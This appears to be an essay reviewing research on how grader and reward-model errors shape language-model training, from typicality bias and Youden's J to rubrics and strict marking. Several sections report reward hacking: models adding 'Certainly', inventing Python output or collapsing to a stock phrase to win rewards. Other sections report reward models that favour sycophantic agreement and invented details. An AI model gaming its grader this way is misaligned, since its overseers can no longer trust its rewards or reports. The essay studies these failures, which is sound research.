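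The critics repaired one of the two reading set-ups by giving the full passage to both the model and its reward model. They also switched to a newer model and had it reason in writing before answering. The reward and the share of correct answers then rose together. When they put the shortened passages back, accuracy dropped sharply but the original pattern didn't return, so the shortening can't have been the only cause. They didn't repeat the trials with human raters. The original team replied that shortening texts is common practice, and that a reward model without the passage resembles a rater with no time to read it.

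Even on that defence, the experiment doesn't test the argument about weaker judges, which concerns a model that knows better than its judge. This model usually couldn't have known the answer, so it had no correct answer to withhold. Kenton and colleagues' later trial comes closer, because their model was somewhat better at mathematics than its unaided judge when its reward rose and its accuracy fell. But both experiments measured the judge's acceptance of wrong answers, and neither counted correct answers that the model had given up because the judge rejected them.

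### Raters' taste for the familiar

A judge can also steer a model even when it makes no mistakes, by preferring answers that look familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) measures this typicality bias and proposes it as a cause of the loss of variety in trained models. The paper cites psychological research in which people like what they have met before, find text more believable when it is easy to read, and examine information less critically when it fits what they already think.

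For any one question, they split the reward R(y) for an answer y into usefulness, familiarity and noise:

R(y) = u(y) + α log q(y) + noise

Here u(y) is the answer's real usefulness, and q(y) is the probability that a base model, one without post-training, would write it. The logarithm of q(y), called the log-likelihood, is higher for more predictable text. The weight α measures how much raters reward predictability regardless of usefulness, and the noise depends only on the question.

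To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same question with equal correctness ratings, the more predictable answer tended to get the higher helpfulness rating. They estimated α at 0.57 using probabilities from Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 using probabilities from GLM 4.5, each with a standard error of 0.07.

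According to the appendix, the log-likelihood in this test is an average per token, so α is the number of reward points associated with a one-unit lead in that average. A lead of one standard deviation multiplied the odds of winning by 1.42 with one base model and 1.47 with the other, which raises an even chance to about 59%. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for differences in correctness gave slightly lower estimates of α, at 0.46 and 0.49.

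A bias of this size would seldom make raters choose a wrong answer over one they can see is right. If the correct answer is one point better on merit, it wins 73% of the time when the two are equally familiar. To be chosen half the time, the wrong answer would need to lead in familiarity by 1/0.57, or about 1.75 units per token. That is nearly three standard deviations, since the published figures imply a standard deviation of about 0.62 in the matched pairs. But if the question is so hard that the rater can see only a 0.2-point difference in merit, a lead of a little over half a standard deviation is enough. Familiarity should therefore matter more as judges get weaker, although Zhang and colleagues didn't compare raters of different ability.

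They also checked four other preference datasets, using five smaller base models and 2,500 pairs from each dataset. The preferred answer was the more predictable one in about 52% to 62% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. This evidence is weaker because the pairs weren't matched for correctness, and good answers may be easier to predict. In one of the datasets, the preferences came from GPT-4 instead of people.

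### How training magnifies a small preference

Training can turn a modest preference into a strong habit. Developers usually reward a model for high scores while penalising it for moving too far from the model it started as. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of its answers have changed. The policy that strikes the best balance gives answer y a probability q*(y), where

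q*(y) ∝ q(y) × exp(R(y)/β)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Putting the biased reward into this formula adds a factor of exp(α log q(y) / β), which is the same as q(y) raised to the power α/β. Multiplying it by the q(y) already there gives

q*(y) ∝ q(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(u(y)/β)

The noise term cancels because it is the same for every answer to a question. If two answers are equally good, the last factor is also the same for both, so only the exponent changes their relative chances. Suppose the base model gives one answer with probability 0.6 and the other with 0.4.

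| α/β | Exponent | Share of the more familiar answer | Share of the less familiar answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 1 | 2 | 69% | 31% |
| 5 | 6 | 92% | 8% |
| 10 | 11 | 99% | 1% |

In the second row, for example, the share is 0.6² / (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.36/0.52, or 69%. The less familiar answer was correct, and no rater had to reject it outright.

The formula uses the log-likelihood of the whole answer, but α was measured using the average log-likelihood per token, so the measured values can't be substituted directly into this exponent. If all answers are T tokens long, the exponent becomes 1 + α/(βT). With α at 0.57 and β at an illustrative 0.1, the exponent is 6.7 for one-token answers but only 1.057 for 100-token answers, which would change the 60:40 split to 61:39.

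The bias can still do harm with long answers, whose total likelihoods usually differ by far more than 0.6 and 0.4 do. An answer that is one standard deviation more typical per token than another gains about 0.35 reward points. Dividing by β gives 3.5, and e^3.5 is about 33, so training would multiply that answer's likelihood relative to the other answer by about 33. These figures assume that training reaches the theoretical optimum and that the estimate of α reflects bias alone.

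The second assumption is doubtful. Two answers with the same correctness rating can differ in clarity, completeness or relevance, and a clear answer may well be easier to predict. Predictable wording can also express an unconventional idea. A strange but valid proof can use very ordinary sentences, so the log-likelihood of the text won't fully capture how strange the proof is.

### What reward models add

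Raters' preferences reach the policy through a reward model, which can exaggerate them or introduce others. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models, four of them at or near the top of a leading benchmark. In the test closest to the alignment argument, they took questions on which a reward model gave its highest score to the right answer, then added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward models favoured the user's wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Training a policy on those scores would reward it for agreeing with users in such cases, even though the reward model scored the right answer highest without the suggestion.

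The reward models also gave lower scores to cautious answers. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of a correct answer reduced their accuracy at telling correct answers from incorrect ones by 22.6% on average. This puts a truthful model at a disadvantage when its answer is unusual, because there is good reason to express uncertainty about such an answer.

Fein and colleagues then looked for a bias towards the writing styles of particular language models. They scored 4,800 answers and measured how much more predictable each was to a given model than to a panel of other models. The correlations between this measure and reward averaged only about 0.1 in absolute value, or roughly 1% of the variation in how the answers ranked, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models, or 4% to 16% of the variation. Some correlations were negative, so these reward models gave lower scores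 to some recognisable styles and higher scores to others.

Correcting a bias can create a new one. The oldest of the five reward models favoured long answers. Developers had trained the newer ones on data chosen to remove that preference, and several now penalised long answers so heavily that they sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) explains that reward models rely on several surface features that tend to occur together and each carry some information about quality, so suppressing one makes the models rely more on the others. Fein and colleagues reduced the biases about length, uncertainty and the order of options by removing a single direction from the reward model's internal activity. This didn't work for the bias towards agreeing with users, and they considered the bias about style too complex for the method.

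Some biases have nothing to do with familiarity. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, used language models to propose possible biases, rewrite answers to add the suspected feature and compare the scores. Skywork-V2-8B, which led the same benchmark at the time, often gave higher scores to answers with three spaces between words, spacing that hardly any reader would find typical.

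The reward model also favored invented details when users asked about events that had never happened. Adding such details raised an answer's score by 2.52 points on average. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a lead of that size means winning about 93% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which the researchers used as a more reliable judge, preferred the invented version in only 16% of comparisons. The reward model gave higher scores to answers that accepted the question's false premise than to an answer that corrected the user.

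### Whether model judges prefer predictable text

Developers increasingly use language models as judges, and those judges might favour text like their own. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare one another's answers in 9,312 trials. Each judge scored answers from another model in its family, but never its own.

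Awuni and colleagues took one model family's answers at a time and compared the support they got from different judges. All four families got more support from their own judge, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points, with Qwen and Yi both at 7.6. Adding human judgements of quality to the analysis didn't reduce the effect. Testing whether a judge favours its own family over the others mixes bias with quality, because a strong family's answers should win more often. On that test, Qwen looked highly biased and Yi looked almost neutral.

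Familiarity may explain much of the effect of family. On average, judges assigned about twice the probability to each token of an answer from their own model family as to each token of an answer from another family. When the researchers adjusted for how predictable the judge found each answer, the effect of family fell by 61%. They caution that this association doesn't establish a cause. Answer order was a bigger problem, since the judges reversed their verdicts in 55.4% of pairs when the two answers swapped places.

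If post-training makes models both write more predictably and prefer predictable writing when they judge, each generation could reinforce the next. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, looked for this in two families of small open models, testing them at each stage of training as writers and judges of very short stories. The writing did become more predictable. When scored by a base model from the opposite family, the trained models' stories were 7% to 9% less surprising per token in one family and about 24% to 25% less surprising in the other.

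When the judges were asked which of two stories was better, their preference for the more predictable one hardly changed with training. No judge's preference grew by as much as one percentage point, and the data made growth of more than about 5 points unlikely even for the pairs that differed most in predictability. One family's base model already preferred predictable stories slightly, by about 2 points on an average pair, so a judge may have some of this bias before it is trained on ratings. The study covers only two families and ten story prompts, but it is evidence against the idea that post-training steadily strengthens the bias.

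Nik Khah and Bahreini also tried to make pairs of stories that were equally good and differed only in predictability, but couldn't do it reliably. Making a model's word choices more random produced less predictable stories, but some contradicted themselves. In one, a river appears on a map and a character then asks how it can be missing from the map. The two researchers read eight pairs without knowing which story was which, and preferred the more predictable story in six. Eight pairs are too few to be conclusive, and four were deliberately extreme cases. Still, a judge who made the same choices would have been reacting partly to real faults, and the HelpSteer raters may have been too.

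## The view that learners outgrow their graders' mistakes

Some researchers who train language models think that rejecting correct answers usually does little lasting harm. A model writes many answers in training, and a grader that rejects some correct ones will usually still pass correct answers more often than incorrect ones. The model then learns more slowly but ends up performing just as well. If the grader rejects answers for something specific, like a formatting mark, the model can stop using it.

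On this view, wrong acceptances are the greater danger because the model can exploit them. Once it finds a phrase that the grader always passes, it can put that phrase in every answer and be rewarded whether or not the answer is correct. A wrong rejection can't be exploited this way and only trains the model to avoid the rejected answer.

### How errors weaken the signal

Suppose a grader rejects a share x of correct answers and accepts a share y of incorrect ones, and that these shares are the same for every kind of answer. Correct answers then get an average mark of 1 − x and incorrect ones an average of y. The difference between them is

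J = (1 − x) − y = 1 − x − y

This is Youden's J, which the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950 for rating medical tests. An answer that has probability c of being correct gets an average mark of

c(1 − x) + (1 − c)y = y + Jc

Training subtracts the group's average mark, which removes y because every answer gets it. The remainder is proportional to J. If one way of answering is right 10 percentage points more often than another, its average mark is 0.1 higher with a perfect grader and 0.1 × J higher with this one. When J is 0, the marks carry no information about correctness, and when J is negative, they push the model towards incorrect answers.

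Gupta and Joshi report error rates for a rule-based checker and a language model checker on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems.

| Checker | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule checker | 10.4% | 0% | 1 − 0.104 − 0 = 0.896 |
| Model verifier | 16.2% | 33.6% | 1 − 0.162 − 0.336 = 0.502 |

A model could learn from either the rule checker or the model verifier, but the model verifier's signal is only 56% as strong. Wrong acceptances account for about two thirds of the model verifier's lost signal.

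### Flipping marks at random

In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) modelled how J affects training from start to finish. In their theory, the share of incorrect answers shrinks towards zero when J is positive, stays the same when J is zero and grows when J is negative. When J is positive, grading errors therefore slow a model's learning but don't change the final result. At a J of 0.5, the model needs roughly twice as many steps as it would with error-free grading.

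They tested this by training a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, on 10,239 Python problems. They found each program's true mark by running it against a set of tests, then flipped marks at random at chosen rates. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems at the first attempt. The table gives its average score over five runs, after two passes through the training problems.

| J | Wrong rejections | Wrong acceptances | Solved after training |
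|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 10% | 20% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 14.6% |
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 50% | 60% | 0.2% |

Even a grader that rejected 70% of correct answers improved the model. But no run with grading errors caught up with the run with an accurate grader, so the experiment supports the theory about the direction of learning but doesn't test the claim about the endpoint. That claim also assumes training without the usual penalty for moving too far from the original model. With the penalty, the theory predicts that the model settles at a level that depends on J and that further training doesn't close the gap.

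Rad and colleagues take the two rows with a J of 0.3 as a sign that wrong acceptances are especially dangerous, but their formulas support a narrower conclusion. Training divides by the standard deviation of the marks, σ, so the gap in advantage between correct and incorrect answers is J/σ, and σ is small when nearly all marks are the same. If 12.8% of answers are correct, the strict grader passes about 4% of all answers, so σ is about 0.19 and the gap is 1.56. The lenient grader passes 74%, so σ is about 0.44 and the gap is 0.68.

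If 87.2% of answers were correct, the two gaps would swap. Random wrong acceptances should therefore do more harm than random wrong rejections when a model is mostly wrong, and less when it is mostly right. This agrees with the theory's result for the last stage of training, where the share of incorrect answers falls in proportion to 1/t² (t is training time) if the grader never rejects a correct answer, but only in proportion to 1/t if it sometimes does. Rad and colleagues present this result as consistent with their experiment, although it suggests the opposite.

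Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, found that a model could learn despite many grading errors. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and reversed every mark on randomly chosen questions. With 40% of questions reversed, the model's best score on MATH-500 was 72.02%, against 75.85% with accurate marks and about 5% before training. At 50%, where J is zero, training collapsed.

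Another experiment in the same paper makes this weaker evidence about grading. Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using phrases such as "First I need to", whether or not its answers were correct. Its score peaked at 70.21%, then fell as the answers grew too long to finish. If a reward that ignores correctness can take a model from 5% to 70%, most of the improvement doesn't depend on accurate marks, and only the last few points can show whether errors matter. Lv and colleagues concluded that the model had already learned to reason before this training, which mainly brought the ability out.

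They also found that Llama-3.1-8B, a weaker reasoner, tolerated errors poorly. Gupta and Joshi report that its training collapsed when grades were reversed on 30% of questions, although J was still 0.4. They also describe a study in which random rewards raised a related Qwen model's MATH-500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for accurate rewards. The random rewards may have helped because the model had already seen the test. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen could reproduce the rest for 54.6% of problems and Llama for 3.8%.

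Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, ran a similar test on programming. They trained Qwen3 8B on 374 short Python problems and tested it on 90 others. With accurate marks, the model averaged 89.0 across two scores from late in training. When they reversed the marks for whole groups of answers, the average stayed within one point of that for error rates up to 20%, and was 2.0 points lower at 30%. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty. At 20%, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

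Reversing a whole group is a fairly gentle kind of error. It turns each advantage A into −A, so if it happens with probability p, the average advantage is

(1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A

which keeps its direction as long as p is below one half. Reversing the marks of individual answers changes their order within the group. Lv and colleagues expected this to have little effect on the final result, but Plesner and colleagues found that it did more harm. At an error rate of 10%, the best score averaged 86.4 when they reversed individual answers and 89.1 when they reversed whole groups, compared with 90.0 for accurate marks. They had only two runs for individual answers.

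### Errors that stay the same

Plesner and colleagues drew the grader's errors anew each time a question came up, so the grader could reject a correct answer in one round and accept it in the next. They note that this doesn't model a grader that makes the same mistake every time, such as the character matcher in the die example.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, make a similar objection to random flips and study wrong answer keys instead. An earlier team had reported that a model improved a great deal even when every key was wrong. Zhu and Kang rechecked that team's data and found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong keys were right. The earlier team had rejected correct answers that were missing from the original key or written differently from it, so its training data was better than it looked.

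After removing those cases, Zhu and Kang trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B entirely on wrong answer keys. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct keys, and did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. The loss grew with the share of wrong keys, from 1.5 points at 10% to 9.8 points at 100%. They also reviewed 600 database questions from a widely used collection and corrected the 372 that had errors. Models trained on the uncorrected versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones.

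Smaller shares of wrong keys often do little damage overall. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes trials that replaced correct keys with the model's own most common wrong answer. In most trials, results stayed close to normal with up to 30% of the keys wrong. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science even with 70% wrong. Llama got worse in those subjects once 50% of the keys were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems.

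But these are averages over all questions. A wrong key rejects the right answer and accepts a particular wrong answer, so J is negative for that question, however high it is for the whole test. A model could improve overall while learning the wrong answer to every question with a bad key, and this wouldn't show in the overall scores.

### Errors that a model can learn to avoid or exploit

Egashira and colleagues ran the most direct test of the claim that wrong acceptances are worse. They trained two models, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B, on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. They chose the difficulty so that both models answered about 20% correctly at the start and about 90% after training with an accurate checker. The correct answers were easy to calculate, so the researchers could give the models faulty marks and still measure their real accuracy.

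They planted one type of error at a time, either random or systematic. The table shows how often each model got a new sum right on the first attempt after 500 training steps.

| What the checker did wrong | Qwen | OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejected 20% of correct answers at random | 85.3% | 89.2% |
| Rejected 50% of correct answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejected correct answers with a common formatting mark | 85.2% | 93.0% |
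| Rejected correct answers without that mark | 85.1% | 84.6% |
| Accepted 20% of incorrect answers at random | 84.0% | 89.7% |
| Accepted 50% of incorrect answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Accepted any answer within 10% of the right number | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepted any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

When the checker rejected answers with the formatting mark, both models stopped using it and then learned almost as well as usual. Egashira and colleagues say that format-based rejections delay learning. That fits Qwen, but OLMo finished about 9 points behind when the checker required the mark, and 13.5 points behind when it rejected half of all correct answers at random. More training might have closed those gaps.

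OLMo also did worse with random wrong rejections than with random wrong acceptances at the 50% rate, as the J/σ formula predicts for a model that is mostly right. Qwen did slightly better with the wrong rejections.

Systematic wrong acceptances did much more damage. When the checker accepted near misses, almost every answer soon got full marks, so the model had little left to learn from and its accuracy stopped rising. When including the word "Certainly" was enough to get an answer accepted, the models added it and mostly kept their correct working, but again had little reason to improve. When the word was "python", they began writing Python code and making up its output, and their accuracy collapsed.

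To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues looked at how often a phrase appeared before training, and whether answers containing it were better or worse than average. "Reason step by" appeared in 12.8% of OLMo's early answers, and those answers were worse than average. Rewarding the phrase brought accuracy down to 2%, because the model repeated its instructions instead of solving the sum. Answers containing "Let me verify" were also worse than average, but they made up only 5.9% of the early answers. The model never took up that phrase, and its accuracy reached 89%.

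The initial error rate was a poor guide to the outcome. A checker that accepted near misses only above the right number, or only below it, made fewer mistakes at first than one that accepted both, but led to worse results. Using the accurate checker on one step in ten was enough to turn most plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required using it on every second step.

The best support for this view comes from the most extreme case of wrong rejection, in which a checker rejected every correct answer written in English. At first, that was nearly all of the correct answers. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo filled its answers with repeated English words, which confused the program that identified the language. Once the checker stopped rejecting their correct answers, both models got better at arithmetic, though later than usual.

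A model can't always escape, however. Egashira and colleagues point out that it can't improve in a subject where the grader rejects every answer.

### The pattern across 58 studies

The survey by Gupta and Joshi found that the kind of error matters more than how often it happens. Random errors mostly slow learning, although they can lower the final score when training time is limited. If the grader accepts wrong answers in a way the model can learn to trigger, learning plateaus or collapses. Systematic errors that the model can't exploit for reward tend to reduce accuracy gradually or have a limited effect.

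Graders' ordinary errors can cause the same collapses as planted ones. In one study in the survey, a model judge too often passed answers that began with a stock phrase, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". Plesner and colleagues also replaced their programming tests with two model judges. The best score was 87.1 with the larger judge and 70.4 with the smaller one. With the smaller judge, the score then fell while the judge's marks kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of correct answers, so wrong acceptances probably explain most of the difference, though each judge was used in only one run.

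Some wrong acceptances are fairly harmless. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined programming tests that missed faults. The share of reward going to faulty programs didn't grow during training in any of three model families, and the effect on new problems stayed within a margin set in advance. But wrong rejections do harm even when researchers haven't planted them. In another study in the survey, repairing a rule checker's wrong rejections raised the final score by 2.6 points.

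The evidence comes from a narrow range of models. Of the 46 studies in the survey that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and most of the tasks were mathematical. Gupta and Joshi also note that the theory of random errors has no equivalent for errors that depend on the answer and that a model can exploit.

### Students that do better than their teachers

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI had already tested whether a model can outgrow a weaker teacher, in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). They trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and then trained a much stronger model on those labels, mistakes included. They measured the result as the share of the gap between the two models that the student recovered:

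(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct labels. A student that scores 70% when its teacher scores 60% and the ceiling is 80% has recovered half the gap between the teacher and the ceiling.

When GPT-4 was trained on a range of language tasks using labels from a model at about GPT-2's level, it typically recovered about half of the performance gap between that model and a GPT-4 trained on correct labels. An extra training term that favored GPT-4's own confident predictions raised this to nearly 80% in some cases. GPT-4 could already do the tasks, so even imperfect labels could bring out that ability, and it copied only some of the weaker model's mistakes.

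The student did much worse on the task most like grading, recovering only about a tenth of the gap when it had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Burns and colleagues also warned that future models might copy human mistakes more easily than GPT-4 copied a small model's, because the text they learn from contains many examples of how people think.

Research in 2025 and 2026 has shifted from models that copy labels to models that learn from rewards, and has shown more clearly how much the results depend on the model's prior knowledge. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that models coped well with faulty rewards on tasks they were already good at. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Llama fitted wrong answer keys almost as fast as correct ones, which suggests it was memorising them. The model in Kenton and colleagues' trial learned to exploit its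 unaided judge's mistakes even after it had surpassed the judge.

### When the rejected method is the better one

Answering in Chinese did not make Qwen less accurate, because a sum has the same answer in every language, but giving up a better method does reduce accuracy.

Suppose a model can solve a type of problem in two ways. The familiar method gives the correct answer 60% of the time, and the grader accepts all of those correct answers. The unfamiliar method gives the correct answer 90% of the time, but the grader accepts only half of those correct answers. The grader rejects every wrong answer. The average reward is then 0.60 for the familiar method and 0.90 × 0.5 = 0.45 for the unfamiliar one, so training drops the better method.

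If the model starts by using each method half the time, 75% of its answers are right and its average reward is 0.525. Once it uses only the familiar method, 60% of its answers are right and its average reward is 0.60. Reward has gone up while accuracy has gone down. This is the usual sign of a model exploiting a grader that accepts wrong answers, but this grader accepts only correct ones.

J does not indicate whether the better method will win. At the start, 75 of every 100 answers are correct and the grader rejects 22.5 of those, or 30%, so J is 0.7. If the grader rejected 30% of correct answers at random, J would still be 0.7, but the better method would win.

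| Method | Right answers | Average reward, 30% of correct answers rejected at random | Average reward, rejections only for the unfamiliar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 60% | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| Unfamiliar | 90% | 0.63 | 0.45 |

J even improves as the model gets worse. Once the model stops using the unfamiliar method, the grader no longer rejects any correct answers, and J reaches 1. The theory of random errors doesn't apply here because it assumes that the grader treats all correct answers alike.

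Training can still favour the better, unfamiliar method when the grader wrongly rejects some of its right answers. With success rates of 90% for the unfamiliar method and 60% for the familiar one, the two earn the same reward if the grader accepts two thirds of the unfamiliar method's right answers (0.90 × 2/3 = 0.60). Training favours the unfamiliar method if the grader accepts more than that, and the familiar method if it accepts less. In general, the break-even acceptance rate is the familiar method's success rate divided by the unfamiliar method's.

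| Familiar method is right | Unfamiliar method is right | Break-even acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 65% | 92% |
| 60% | 75% | 80% |
| 60% | 90% | 67% |
| 30% | 90% | 33% |
| 0% | 90% | 0% |

Grading errors most easily block small improvements. A new method that is right 65% of the time scores lower than a familiar one that is right 60% of the time if the grader rejects just 8% of the new method's correct answers and none of the familiar method's. On problems the familiar method can never solve, the new method will score higher as long as the grader occasionally accepts its answers and the model tries it often enough to have one accepted.

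When the grader also accepts wrong answers, the familiar method benefits more because it produces more of them. The grader must then accept a larger share of the unfamiliar method's correct answers for that method to match the familiar one. If the grader accepted 33.6% of wrong answers from both methods, as the model verifier did on MATH-500, that share would rise from 67% to 78%.

A capable model might avoid the loss by learning which problems the familiar method fails on and using the unfamiliar one only for those. It could also learn to explain the unfamiliar method in a way the grader accepts, which would reverse the incentive once the acceptance rate passed two thirds. Training can reinforce either strategy only if the model sometimes tries it.

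Neither the experiments described here nor the 16 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's table of outcomes tested a grader that accepts a better method less often than a worse one. Egashira and colleagues came closest, but the wrong rejections they planted were either random or based on format or language, which the models could change without changing how they did the sums.

A proper test would also need a comparison run with an accurate grader, because training can eliminate a method even if the grader never rejects it. In the theory of Rad and colleagues, where each method is either always right or always wrong, the correct method that is most common at the start eventually crowds out the other correct ones, even with perfect marks.

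## The view that strict marking is worth the good answers it loses

A grader that credits only half of a better method's correct answers can push a model towards a worse method. Defenders of strict marking can accept this and still prefer strict graders, because lenient marking has risks too. Examiners worry that a candidate's mark will depend on who reads the work, and some AI safety researchers worry about rewarding a strange answer that turns out to be harmful.

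### Shared criteria

If every marker decides privately what good work looks like, two equally good candidates can get different grades. Ragupathi and Lee (2020), in *Beyond Fairness and Consistency in Grading*, give the usual case for rubrics, which is that markers give more similar grades and students know in advance what the markers want. A fixed standard also gives candidates something to challenge. Daniel Lowen could prove ETS wrong about the pyramid question because the company had committed itself to one answer, whereas a student who loses marks for a lack of flair has no comparable claim to disprove.

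A 2007 review by Anders Jonsson and Gunilla Svingby, *The Use of Scoring Rubrics*, quoted by Ragupathi and Lee, concluded that rubrics can make scoring more reliable, especially when they score separate criteria, apply to a specific topic and come with sample answers or training for markers. In *A review of rubric use in higher education*, Reddy and Andrade (2010) also found that rubrics tend to lead markers to interpret students' work in fairly similar ways, but they called for more rigorous methods and more attention to validity.

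The newest review suggests that researchers haven't fully answered that call. Ellison (2026), in *A systematic review of rubric types and their influence on marking*, examined 63 studies from higher education and cites eleven to support the finding that rubrics make grading more consistent. Much of this evidence is staff and student opinion, which is weaker than measured agreement between markers. Only 39 of the 63 studies described their rubrics in enough detail for Ellison to classify them fully, and the successful ones shared no single design feature.

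The evidence against rubrics may be weaker still. In *A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics*, Panadero and Jonsson (2020) examined 27 critical publications and found that, with few exceptions, the evidence behind the criticisms was neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Jonsson had also co-written the favourable 2007 review. Chartered College's *Revitalising rubrics*, a summary for teachers, adds that most of the remaining criticisms disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve their work rather than to give it a final score. This is less reassuring for exams, since their purpose is to produce a final score.

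Agreement between markers also doesn't show that they are right. Everyone who marked the pyramid question from the original key would have agreed on the wrong answer, and the Western Australian writing test looked highly reliable while its rubric was distorting the scores.

Still, a rubric can direct markers' attention to better things. Five experienced English teachers at a private university in Korea graded 20 short student essays without a rubric, and mentioned grammar more often than anything else when explaining their grades. Each then regraded five of the essays with a rubric that emphasised ideas, supporting detail and the author's voice. Eighteen of the 25 grades changed, and every teacher's average went up. One teacher had given an essay a C+ because its sentences were simple and it wasn't a proper paragraph. With the rubric, he gave the writer credit for a personal voice and raised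 the grade to a B+.

This was a small experiment, and no single teacher's average rose by a statistically significant amount. The researcher had also designed the rubric to favour ideas, and one teacher attributed her higher grades to its lenient descriptions of weak work. The clearest finding is that experienced teachers will follow a rubric even when they dislike parts of it. A student with good ideas and clumsy grammar would therefore gain or lose depending on whether the rubric rewards ideas or tidy sentences.

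Markers with less experience may not follow the rubric so well. Ragupathi and Lee cite a 2010 study by Ali Reza Rezaei and Michael Lovorn, who concluded that rubrics were unlikely to improve reliability or validity unless markers were trained to use them. The study's rubric gave organisation and content 75% of the weight and mechanics only 10%, but grammar and mechanics still strongly influenced the raters.

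### Work that a marker can follow

Examiners also expect candidates to show their working. If the pupil who subtracted without borrowing had written only the answer, the marker couldn't have told a valid method from a lucky guess. On this view, a candidate who gives an unconventional answer has to show the marker why it is correct, and may fairly lose marks for not doing so.

STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, has applied a version of this rule to professional researchers. Its 2027 programme committee was concerned that AI tools now let people produce papers on important open problems without understanding them. In response, according to STOC's *Explaining the New Policies*, the committee limited each author to five submissions, made submissions public under the authors' names, and required a video in which an author explains the work. Authors and reviewers may both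 use AI.

The video must last about 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author on screen. It can't supply a missing proof or correct a mistake in the paper. Reviewers don't have to watch it, and the paper remains the main thing they judge. But STOC's *Author Video Instructions* let reviewers reject a paper solely because the talk is poor, without considering its technical merits. A correct and important proof could therefore be rejected because its author explained it badly in the video.

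The committee has two reasons to accept that risk. A conference is a meeting place, so a speaker who can't answer basic questions is of little use to the audience. Reviewers' time is also scarce. The two previous conferences each received about 800 submissions, and the committee thought 1,200 to 1,600 was a reasonable forecast for 2027, but STOC lists 1,665 submissions.

Rejection also does less harm here than in an exam. STOC's *Call for Papers* requires authors to post every paper on a public server before the submission deadline, so other researchers can still read and use a proof that the conference turns down. A correct answer that a grader rejects in training has no such second chance to be read and used. STOC will announce its decisions on February 1, 2027, so nobody yet knows how many good papers the rule will exclude.

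### When a grader can't tell brilliant from harmful

In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move against the champion Lee Sedol, known as Move 37, that looked like a blunder to top players. After the game they recognised it as brilliant. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) uses Move 37 to explain why a grader might refuse to reward what it doesn't understand.

Go has exact rules for winning, so a strange move that wins is a good move. Most work that people want from AI has no such rules, and the reward only approximates what they want. A strange plan that earns a high reward may be a good one that people have missed, or a bad one that exploits a fault in the reward. Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that overseers can't always tell which it is, or even notice that it could be either.

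How strict such a grader should be depends on the two kinds of mistake. Let p be the chance that an unfamiliar answer is correct, A the cost of a wrong acceptance and R the cost of a wrong rejection. Accepting the answer has an expected cost of (1 − p)A, and rejecting it has an expected cost of pR. Accepting is cheaper when

(1 − p)A < pR, which is the same as p > A / (A + R)

Suppose accepting a wrong answer does 9 units of harm and rejecting a correct one does 1. A grader should then accept an answer only if it has at least a 90% chance of being correct, and should reject an unfamiliar answer with an 80% chance. On average, four out of five such answers are correct, so rejecting all five does 4 units of harm, while accepting them all does 9.

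Whether strict marking is worthwhile depends on how reliable the system is. The table shows the total loss for 100 unfamiliar answers when the grader can't tell which are correct and has to treat them all alike.

| Unfamiliar answers that are correct | Cost of rejecting all | Cost of accepting all | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 450 | Reject |
| 80% | 80 | 180 | Reject |
| 90% | 90 | 90 | Equal |
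| 95% | 95 | 45 | Accept |
| 99% | 99 | 9 | Accept |

The first column covers only unfamiliar answers. A system that is right 99% of the time overall could be right far less often when its answers differ from what graders expect.

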